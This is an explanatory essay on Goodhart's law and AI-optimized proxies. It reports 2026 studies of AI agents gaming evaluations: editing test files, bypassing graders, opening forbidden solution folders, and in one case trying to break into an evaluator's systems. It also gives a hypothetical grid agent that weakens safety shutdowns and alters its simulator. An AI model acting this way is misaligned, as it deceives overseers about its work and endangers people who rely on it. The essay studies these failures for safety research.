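# Do AI-optimized proxies keep the conditions that protected past metrics?

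## What is the argument, and what are the five conditions?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people turn it into a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in 1975. Several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the banks adopted the target (Thomas and Uminsky, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, 2020). Goodhart wrote that a stable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The shorter version about measures and targets spread after the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in 1997.

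A goal here is what people want to improve, such as health, learning, or working software. Goals are usually hard to observe, so people watch a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. They use clicks to find out what readers like, test scores to find out who teaches well, and arrests to find out about crime. A proxy becomes a metric when an institution publishes or rewards it. Optimization pressure is how hard and how often a person or system searches for ways to raise the proxy. Faking means raising the proxy without advancing the goal, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. For example, when England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments in the 2000s, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances and counted stretchers in hallways as "beds".

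Manheim and Garrabrant identify four kinds of divergence between a proxy and its goal. First, selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck, so the winners are on average less good than their scores suggest. Second, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in a breeze may read too low in a storm. Third, someone can change the number directly, like a teacher who alters marks. Fourth, other people may have their own aims, as in the story (possibly a legend) about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. The damage depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially critical for AI. Thomas and Uminsky add that training a machine-learning model consists of adjusting it to improve a numerical score, which makes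 the measure the target from the start.

Still, Goodhart's law is a tendency with exceptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines a range of mathematical outcomes, from a proxy that stays informative however hard people optimize it to one whose optimization drives the goal to its minimum.

Child mortality looks like one of the exceptions, and the puzzle is why decades of pressure to lower it did not ruin it as a metric. The Sustainable Development Goals, which the world's governments adopted in 2015, ask every country to cut its under-five mortality rate to 25 or fewer deaths per 1,000 live births by 2030. *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (Parrou and Kraus, 2026) reports that one child in 11 died before the age of five in 1990, and one in 27 in 2024. The rate still seems to track what people cared about. Our World in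 Data's *Child mortality rate* treats it as an indicator of general living conditions, because a low rate requires good healthcare, nutrition, clean water, sanitation and maternal health together. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that the pace of improvement has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. If governments had learned to fake the figure, it would probably have kept falling on schedule.

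### Five protective conditions

According to the argument examined here, five protective conditions in the setting kept past metrics tied to their goals.

- The outcome is hard to fake. When the event behind the number is conspicuous and costly to counterfeit, the cheapest way to a better score is to improve the thing itself. A roofer can write a neat invoice for bad work, but the first heavy rain settles the matter.

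- The measurer is independent of the measured. The measurer is the body that runs the measurement and reports the result, and if it gains nothing from a good score, the people under scrutiny cannot simply write the score down for themselves. Learner drivers take their test with an examiner, and their own instructor has no say in the result.

- Several indicators overlap. A trick that lifts one indicator usually leaves the others where they were, and the mismatch gives it away. The law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, among them quality of work, mentoring and client service.

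- The optimizers are slow. If people need months or years to find and spread a new trick, the measurer has time to complete the repair loop, that is, to notice the faking, fix the metric and put the fix into use. Teachers who drill their pupils on last year's exam questions meet a new paper this year.

- Human judgment stays in the loop. Somebody who understands the goal looks at the cases behind the number and can overrule it. An employer who receives a flawless CV still interviews the candidate.

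Child mortality met several of these conditions at once. Deaths are hard to hide from a family. In most developing countries the estimates rest on household surveys that ask women whether their children have survived, and statisticians combine the answers with whatever censuses and death registers exist, as UNICEF's *Looking ahead* explains. But only about 60 countries have registration systems that accurately record all births and deaths, and UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) acknowledges major gaps in the data from the countries where most children die. A national household survey can cost several million dollars, and the Demographic and Health Surveys programme, which financed such surveys in more than 90 countries, has lost its funding, according to IDinsight's *Why survey data should be here to stay*. These conditions depend on people to maintain them, so they can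 lapse even without AI.

### The argument in three steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Some past metrics kept tracking their goals under heavy optimization pressure because the five conditions protected them.
2. When a fast AI system optimizes a proxy that it can influence, the conditions weaken.
3. So the good record of those past metrics is poor evidence that AI-optimized proxies will keep tracking their goals.

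The idea behind step 2 goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano compares two tasks. If I want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, I can try many approaches and keep whichever works. If I want to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error doesn't work, because I have no quick way to tell whether I have succeeded. I have to understand what I am doing. The post also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction with helping someone live well.

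In each pair, the measurable task is already the easier one. Christiano claims that machine learning "will widen the gap" because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. In his account, proxies work for a while but later stop tracking the goals they stand for. Police forces with powerful AI, for example, would at first bring complaints down and make citizens feel safer, but eventually they would do this by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano expects people to keep fixing the proxies for some time, until the process of fixing them is also aimed at something easy to measure.

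The post's argument is based on how trial and error works and includes no measurements. It describes only what would happen if people fail to solve intent alignment, roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Christiano wrote in the comments that the median outcome was people solving it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

A year later, Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) set out the story step by step. Measurable goals are easier to pursue, and machine learning is especially good at pursuing them, so institutions deploy AI systems aimed at proxies and give them more and more influence. By the time the proxies diverge from the goals, people can no longer take that influence back. Clarke also explicitly compared this with the past. Human institutions have corrective mechanisms such as checks and balances, and the people in them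 have common sense, but it is not obvious that AI systems pursuing measurable goals would have either. Neither post lists the five conditions, but Clarke's comparison suggests the idea behind them, that something in the old arrangements gave protection that the new ones may lack.

### What would have to be true

Step 1 is a claim about causes, so listing the features of a metric that lasted is not enough to support it. A fairer test compares two measurements of the same thing that differ in one condition, and Ethiopian vaccination figures come close to that. For 2015, reports from health facilities put coverage with a standard childhood vaccine at 96%, while a household survey found 53% (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021, *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*). Health officials in every region mentioned false reporting, and one explained that workers who report high performance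 win recognition. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) found that official figures exceeded household survey results across several African countries, including under an aid programme that rewarded reported vaccination rates.

This is decent evidence that independence matters, but it doesn't show how much, because the surveys also had errors. In an earlier survey, researchers compared caretakers' memories with clinic records for 595 Ethiopian children. Coverage was 77.6% according to the records and 47.4% according to the caretakers. Forgetting probably explains some of the gap between clinic and survey figures.

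Other explanations could also account for the metrics that lasted. Child mortality, for example, measures most of what anyone wants from a programme to save children's lives, which leaves little room for faking, no matter who does the counting. If this closeness to the goal is the main reason these metrics lasted, the five conditions matter less than step 1 implies, and an AI-optimized proxy would be fairly safe whenever it was equally close to its goal.

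Step 2 depends heavily on the words "that it can influence". If an AI system decides where to send vaccines while surveyors go on asking mothers about their children, it has little more influence over the mortality figure than a health ministry had. If the same system wrote the clinics' reports, it would have much more. The step also needs an account of how many conditions have to fail. The conditions overlap, so a proxy might lose one or two and still work. For example, slow repair does little harm if nobody can fake the outcome. AI could also strengthen a condition, for instance by checking every clinic record where human auditors could only sample a few.

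Clarke had argued that people who tamper with a measurement tend to get caught because human institutions are fairly easy to see into, whereas similar tampering might go unnoticed in machine-learning systems, which are hard to interpret. Clarke's example was CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that affected officers' pay and promotion. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied under Clarke's post that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than people, so replacing people with them one at a time should make little difference, but that a single system replacing a whole institution might well be more opaque. Clarke accepted the distinction and said the argument was meant to be about whole institutions. I don't think the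 exchange settles much, but it shows that step 2 tends to leave out whether the AI takes over a clerk's job or the entire department.

Step 3 only removes one reason for confidence, and no prediction follows from it alone. Someone who accepts it can still trust a particular proxy on other grounds, such as direct checks against the goal. An imperfect proxy also need not be a disaster. Clarke gives the example of the pressure on academics to publish, which distorts research somewhat but may still do more good than harm.

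### Two readings of step 2

"The conditions weaken" can mean two things. On the default reading, they weaken unless somebody deliberately maintains or rebuilds them. On the no-repair reading, they weaken and stay weak, because restoring them is technically too hard or because no one with the power to restore them has the incentive.

Christiano's point about the widening gap supports the default reading. The no-repair reading needs more, and most of what it needs is in Clarke's post, which gives five reasons why a world of AI systems chasing proxies might get stuck:

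- Anyone who holds back loses ground to competitors.
- The people who profit lobby against regulation.
- Nobody can be sure that things are going badly, since the measured quantities all look good.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves may resist correction, because correction would lower their scores.

Clarke's precedents are climate change, the agricultural revolution and the colonization of New Zealand. They show that groups of people can get locked into a course that harms them. However, none involved an AI system or a faked metric, and Clarke calls them "far from decisive".

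The researcher Carl Shulman took the opposite view in a comment under Christiano's post. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better aligned ones and to undo much of the existing damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks on social media. A half-broken state would then be unstable, because people would either repair it or lose the power to repair anything.

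The two readings call for different evidence. Cases in which AI systems, as companies deploy them, fake the proxies they work on are enough to support the default reading, but they are weak evidence about whether a determined measurer could have stopped the faking. A single well-documented repair that lasted under heavy pressure would count strongly against the no-repair reading but not against the default reading. The difference also matters a lot in practice, because if only the default reading is true, the metrics that lasted are still worth studying to learn what somebody would have to rebuild.

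## When does pushing harder on a proxy start to hurt the goal?

A small model with made-up numbers helps illustrate when optimizing a proxy harder improves the goal, when it harms the goal, and what role the protective conditions play.

### Dividing effort between real work and faking

An agent (a person, a company or an AI system) can use at most B units of effort. Real gains v advance the goal and take v²/(2k) units of effort. Fake gains f raise only the score and take f²/(2g). Because of the squares, each further unit of gain takes more effort than the one before. A higher k makes real work easier, and a higher g makes faking easier. The grader can't tell the two kinds of gain apart, so the score is v + f, and the agent tries to maximize it.

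The next unit of real gain costs v/k and the next unit of fake gain costs f/g. If one were cheaper than the other, the agent would shift effort towards it, so at the best split v/k = f/g. The budget then gives

v = k·√(2B/(k+g)) and f = g·√(2B/(k+g)).

With B = 10, k = 4 and g = 1, the square root is 2, so v = 8, f = 2 and the score is 10. If faking becomes easier and g rises to 12, the score rises to about 17.9 while v falls to about 4.5. Someone watching only the score would see an improvement of almost 80%, even though the real gains fell by 44%.

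Suppose audits catch most of the faking, so each fake unit adds only 0.2 to the score. The agent now maximizes v + 0.2f, and the same steps give v = k·√(2B/(k + 0.2²·g)), or about 8.5. The agent still produces about 5.1 fake units, but they add only 1.0 to the score.

| Illustrative case | Ease of faking (g) | Payoff per fake unit | Real gains (v) | Fake gains (f) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
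| Faking is hard | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Faking is easy | 12 | 1 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| Faking is easy, with audits | 12 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 9.5 |

The audits have a large effect here because the formula squares the payoff. With a payoff of 0.2, g would have to reach 25 before v fell back to 8. These numbers depend on the cost curve.

The ease of faking, g, represents how hard the outcome is to fake, and the payoff per fake unit represents three other conditions. The first is an independent measurer, who keeps the audits honest. An agent that controls its own audit can raise the payoff back to 1. The second is the use of several indicators. If the score is the average of five indicators and a trick lifts only one of them, the payoff is 0.2 even without audits. The third is a person who looks at the cases. If that person throws out four fakes in five, the payoff is also 0.2.

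The model leaves out the optimizer's speed. It has only one round, so new tricks can't spread and the measurer can't repair anything. It includes human judgment only as a way to catch fakes, which leaves out people noticing that the score measures the wrong thing. It also treats the payoff as fixed, although a capable system might search for ways past the audit.

In this model, a bigger budget alone never hurts the goal, because v grows with the square root of B. With g = 12 and no audits, an agent with a budget of 32 would be back at v = 8, with 24 units of fake gains on top. A very capable AI system could therefore produce more real improvement than its predecessors and also a far more inflated score.

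That changes if the faking does damage. For example, ambulances with patients queuing inside can't answer other calls. Suppose each fake unit destroys h units of the goal. The net gain is then (k − h·g)·√(2B/(k+g)), which is negative when h is larger than k/g. With k = 4 and g = 12, that threshold is 1/3. Above it, every increase in effort does more harm to the goal, while the score keeps rising.

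### Features that the proxy leaves out

In the effort model, real work always raises the score because the score includes it, but many proxies leave out part of the goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth analyses this case with a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. True utility can depend on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them.

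If an optimizer pushes such a proxy to its maximum, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy measures, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

Whether optimizing a proxy is harmful depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, and the value of a state is x + y. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.3, for a total of about 6.6. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if x and y both started at 3, but raises it slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if both started at 2.

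Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had based their own argument on a technical condition called Compactness. Neth has two objections to it. It guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall low enough, and in the example the floor at zero can prevent that. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

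- **Minimal Balance:** in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state, but it may still improve on the present.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

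Actual Balance seems plausible for many institutions. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Publishing more papers might make up for some loss of significance, but no number of papers would make up for losing it entirely.

These results describe only the end point of optimization, not how quickly the damage arrives. A health ministry that maximized only child survival would also take resources from everything the mortality rate omits, such as care for the elderly. Real ministries never came close to this because they had other duties and limited power. Past metrics may therefore have worked well partly because the pressure on them was weak, which is a separate explanation from the five conditions.

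### When the highest scores are mostly error

A search can also go wrong when nobody is faking anything, because the highest scorers are partly lucky. Suppose a system keeps the candidate with the highest score, and the score equals the goal plus a random error. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that the result depends on the tails of the goal and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values of each become rare. Height has a light tail, since nobody is twice as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people have thousands of times the average.

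With light tails, values quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. Among values of a normal distribution that are at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a fairly good candidate with a fairly lucky error. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, about half of each extra point of score is a gain in the goal, so selecting harder on the proxy is inefficient but still improves the goal.

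With heavy tails, a very high score most likely comes from either the goal or the error being enormous while the other is ordinary. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous part is almost always the error. The expected goal then rises under mild selection but falls back to the level of a random pick under strong selection, an outcome the post calls catastrophic. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the goal and that its tail is heavier by more than a linear factor. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential one, as it is for normal or bounded errors, the expected goal keeps rising without limit as selection gets stronger.

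Even when a score correlates highly with the goal, selecting too hard on the score can hurt the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates how selective one can safely be when the error has a heavy tail and the goal has an upper limit. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.9 supports keeping roughly the top 49% of candidates, and a correlation of 0.99 supports keeping the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

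The goal's distribution also matters. In one of their calculations, the goal had a heavy tail too, though a lighter one than the error, and harm began only when selection was as strict as one candidate in about 4 million. By the rule of thumb, it would have begun near one in 256. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy gets better as people select harder on it.

All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal. That independence also guarantees that selection does no worse than a random pick. A reader replied under the post that the assumption is implausible, since a proxy may work only in ordinary situations. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of smiling dummies. Similarly, an expert's usually informative opinion of a research proposal would stop being informative if the proposal manipulated the expert with superhuman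 skill.

Faking is an obvious reason why a proxy's error might not be independent of the goal. A clinic that vaccinates few children has the most to gain from an inflated report, so the largest errors may occur where vaccination rates are lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with this structure, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Selecting harder on the proxy then drives the expected value of the goal down without limit. An independent measurer shrinks the errors and can also break the link between bad results and large errors.

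Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the rule about tails can mislead when the goal and the error are dependent. If both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising under selection, just as it does when they are independent. But in their heavy-tailed example, selection pushes the goal to its minimum, and the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

Heavy tails could arise on their own when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 random settings, test scores and users' true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the best test score (61,099) scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while the highest true satisfaction among the settings was 56,539.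 El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive and don't offer it as evidence about real recommenders.

### Overoptimization in reward models

Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can increase the amount of optimization step by step. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then optimize the language model to score highly on the reward model, which is a proxy for what people want.

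In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a proxy is optimized harder. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

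The experiments used two methods to optimize for the proxy score. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the language model itself to make answers with high proxy scores more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The curves have simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimization has moved the model's answers from the original ones. The gain R in the gold score was approximately

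- R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly it wears off, and both differ between the two methods. According to the formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, while the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit does not come only from matching data they had already seen.

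Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks and a gentler decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring, though the result comes from only two sizes.

Independent errors that are normal or tightly bounded could not have caused the decline in the gold score, because the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization pushes answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

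An important limitation of this older experiment is that its "true" score was the output of a model. The curves therefore show the gap between the proxy and this gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. The researchers also considered their language models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

More human judgment moves the peak outward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, the achievable gain grows only like the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

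M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't help anyone do better than the best of those 2M. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best answer improves slowly as the pool grows. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiment, raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 40% and roughly doubles the divergence worth allowing. Doubling the pressure a proxy can usefully take requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

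The experiments fitted this pattern well. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so it is more certain that peak gains grow slowly than that they follow this exact formula. The true score again came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues selected among or reweighted existing answers without training a language model on the proxy. If human comparisons behave similarly, keeping people involved gets expensive quickly as optimization gets stronger, at least when they supply training labels in advance.

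### Safe below a threshold, catastrophic above it

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more alarming result about proxies that carry limited information. In their setup, a designer gives an agent an objective that scores outcomes. The agent learns how the world works, then chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

They compare its performance with two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do if it knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of very competently pursuing an essentially arbitrary objective, which could mean rearranging the world in ways nobody wants. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two.

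The main theorem gives a minimum for the information I that the proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

I ≥ D(s ‖ u) / p.

Here s is the safety threshold, and u is the average value of pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. D, a KL divergence, measures how far apart s and u are. The term p is the highest average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. If p is tiny, any single good outcome the designer names will probably be unattainable, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives.

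A companion theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, covers weaker agents. However little information is available, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree beats the harmless baseline. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed plans turn out better than others. Together, the two results describe a proxy that is useful under limited optimization pressure but becomes catastrophic when the pressure goes too far.

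Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. A weak agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one could reduce the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. The risk of a huge blackout would rise while the score improved.

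The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent is close to a perfect optimizer, and that the objective stays fixed after the start and depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. It also assumes that an outcome's value cannot be inferred from whether it is attainable or from the value of other outcomes, although an extension lets the agent generalize within clusters of similar outcomes. Human preferences have much more structure than that, so the real requirement could be far lower.

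The bound also depends heavily on its inputs. With the illustrative values s = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are guesses about a hypothetical agent. The bound is only a minimum, so a small value wouldn't prove that a proxy is safe.

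The theorem assumes a fixed objective, and this assumption matters most for choosing between the default and no-repair readings. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they know about it, but leave open whether continually updating the objective can prevent catastrophe. So the theorem supports the claim that a proxy nobody updates eventually fails under enough pressure, but it doesn't show that repair must fail.

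### Finding the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful part of these curves is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The gap between the proxy and what people want can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so they think the gap is unlikely to have a light tail. Nobody can write the goal down mathematically, so nobody can calculate the tail or predict where further optimization will start to hurt the goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

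Their point about location is stronger than their point about the default. The results on tails hold for particular families of distributions, and not knowing a tail's shape is no evidence that it is heavy. But the proxy score gives little warning, because it rises both before and after the goal peaks. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they could compute the gold score at every step. With a deployed system, somebody would have to measure the goal directly at several levels of pressure to see when it stopped improving.

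The mathematics doesn't give the value of g for a coding agent, the tail of the errors in a hospital's figures, or how far a current model is from Marklund's threshold, so these still have to be measured. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications, since a theorem about tails is of little use for a proxy whose errors nobody has measured.

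## Are outcomes still hard to fake when an AI produces them?

Events such as a bridge collapse or a child's death are hard to fake, but the numbers that report them are only as reliable as the checking behind them. Traffic tests a bridge every day, in weather the builder didn't choose, and nobody can undo a collapse by editing a record. A clinic can leave a child's death out of its register, but the child will still be missing from the household when a surveyor visits.

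A software test is a small program that runs new code on a fixed list of inputs and compares the results with expected answers. The test result is a few characters in a computer's memory, sometimes on the machine where the code's author is working. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) call this a structural vulnerability for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. If a single test score decides success, an agent can raise it by compromising the evaluation, without improving its work.

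Software eventually gets tested in real use. If a payroll program pays people the wrong amount, they will complain, even if it passed its tests. But complaints take weeks, and developers who train an AI system need a huge number of scores quickly. They therefore use checks that are automatic and cover a fixed list of cases, which makes them both fast and easy to fake. Bridges lose some of their protection against faking in the same way when an AI designs them, because the agent gets its score from a structural simulation long before anyone builds the bridge.

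*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measures how easily AI models can fake success on ordinary tests. Researchers told three leading models to look for ways to pass 1,860 computer tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models could not see the checking code, but they succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. An AI judge separated the fakes from real solutions, and the researchers found no false positives in the first 49 tasks they checked by hand. The figure shows how many tests models can fake when told to try, but not how often they would try without being told.

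### Two ways to pass without succeeding

Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that plans delivery routes and supplies 20 examples with good routes. The agent can fake success in two ways. It can bypass the grader, for instance by changing the checking program or submitting a stored solution it found. It can also write a program that does well on those 20 examples but badly on new ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems that allows both, since agents can edit the test files or write the expected answers into their code.

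Schools have the same two problems. Teachers can bypass the grader by altering marks, or fit the visible cases by drilling students on last year's exam questions. Traffic tests a bridge without either problem, because no one can edit the traffic and it always brings new cases.

Bypassing the grader usually breaks a rule, and someone reading the agent's log can often find where it happened. Fitting the visible cases is harder to identify. It ranges from deliberately storing the answers to tuning a program meant to solve the task without noticing that it depends on quirks of the available examples. Both count as faking, but many people would call only the deliberate version cheating.

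The remedies also differ. Moving the grader to a separate machine stops an agent from altering it, but a program that works only on the 20 examples will still pass. Hidden examples expose that program, unless the agent can find and read them. A tester therefore needs both remedies.

### How often models try

Four sets of results from 2026 show how often models cheat when nobody asks them to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reviewed AISI's own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by the safety company Gray Swan, reports results on more ordinary tasks, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its design. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models on multi-step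 data and programming tasks with shortcuts available. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested them on 20 problems from three large open-source projects, in a sealed environment that contained no answers.

| Study | Design | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Several leading models on cyber tests | Attempts at a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules | Every model made attempts in some of its runs |
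| Gray Swan, December | 20 models, 25 scenarios in 11 environments, five repeats | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of runs, averaged over scenarios |
| Thaman, May | 13 models from 2024 and 2025, each on 40 task instances and 35 chains of tasks | Any of six kinds of exploit, even if the answer is also correct | 0% to 13.9% |
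| Gui, November | Eight models and a Claude baseline, three runs per task | Searching for an existing answer beyond what an engineer could legitimately use | Attempts on 18 of 20 tasks, with no overall rate |

AISI found no clear trend, in either direction, between how capable a model is and how much it cheats. Its researchers think the details of training matter a lot, and the other results fit that. Gray Swan's highest and lowest rates are 62 percentage points apart, although both models come from leading companies. Gui observed almost nothing suspicious from the baseline, Claude Opus 4.8. The model's only flagged behaviour came on a task about a broken build system, where looking through installed packages is part of the task.

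So a model's training can provide some protection even when the test provides none. None of the five conditions covers this, because a health ministry could not train its officials to be less willing to cheat. But it is hard to know how far to trust this protection. With 25 scenarios and five repeats, a rate of 0.8% could be as little as one run in 125. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Some models may also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested.

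The protection weakens as tasks get harder. Thaman made honest work harder by adding data and tightening limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rise for Sonnet alone could be chance, but the pattern across the models is unlikely to be. In Gui's experiment, the two tasks without any attempts at faking were among the easier ones. The effort model predicts this because the ratio of fake to real gains, g/k, grows when real work gets harder, even if faking gets no easier.

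In an extreme case at AISI, a misconfigured test was impossible to solve, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

Better test environments reduced cheating. In Thaman's ordinary setup, which copied common practice, the average exploit rate was 6.5%. It fell to 0.8% after changes such as restricting file access, protecting the checking code and verifying intermediate steps. The task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the restrictions did not hinder honest work. The study cannot show how long these gains would last against stronger models, and Thaman expects diminishing returns unless testers keep improving their defences.

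### Why the rates have no meaningful average

These results don't support a single estimate of how often AI systems cheat, because the same models can cheat rarely on one test and on most tasks in another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four models on two existing benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%.

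The models' ranking also changed between evaluations. In their own experiment, Roth and colleagues left solutions and tests in a folder, with a note asking agents not to explore it, and used software to record every access. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in this experiment and least often on ImpossibleBench. If the evaluations were all noisy measures of one underlying tendency to cheat, the ranking should have been roughly stable.

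Instructions can change the rate just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the forbidden files in 34.5% of runs without a warning, in 15.9% after a general warning against unintended solutions, and in none after an instruction not to open solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose at first, from 47.7% without a warning to 59.8% with the general one. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's Astra model play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your ability" to the model's own reasoning, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all.

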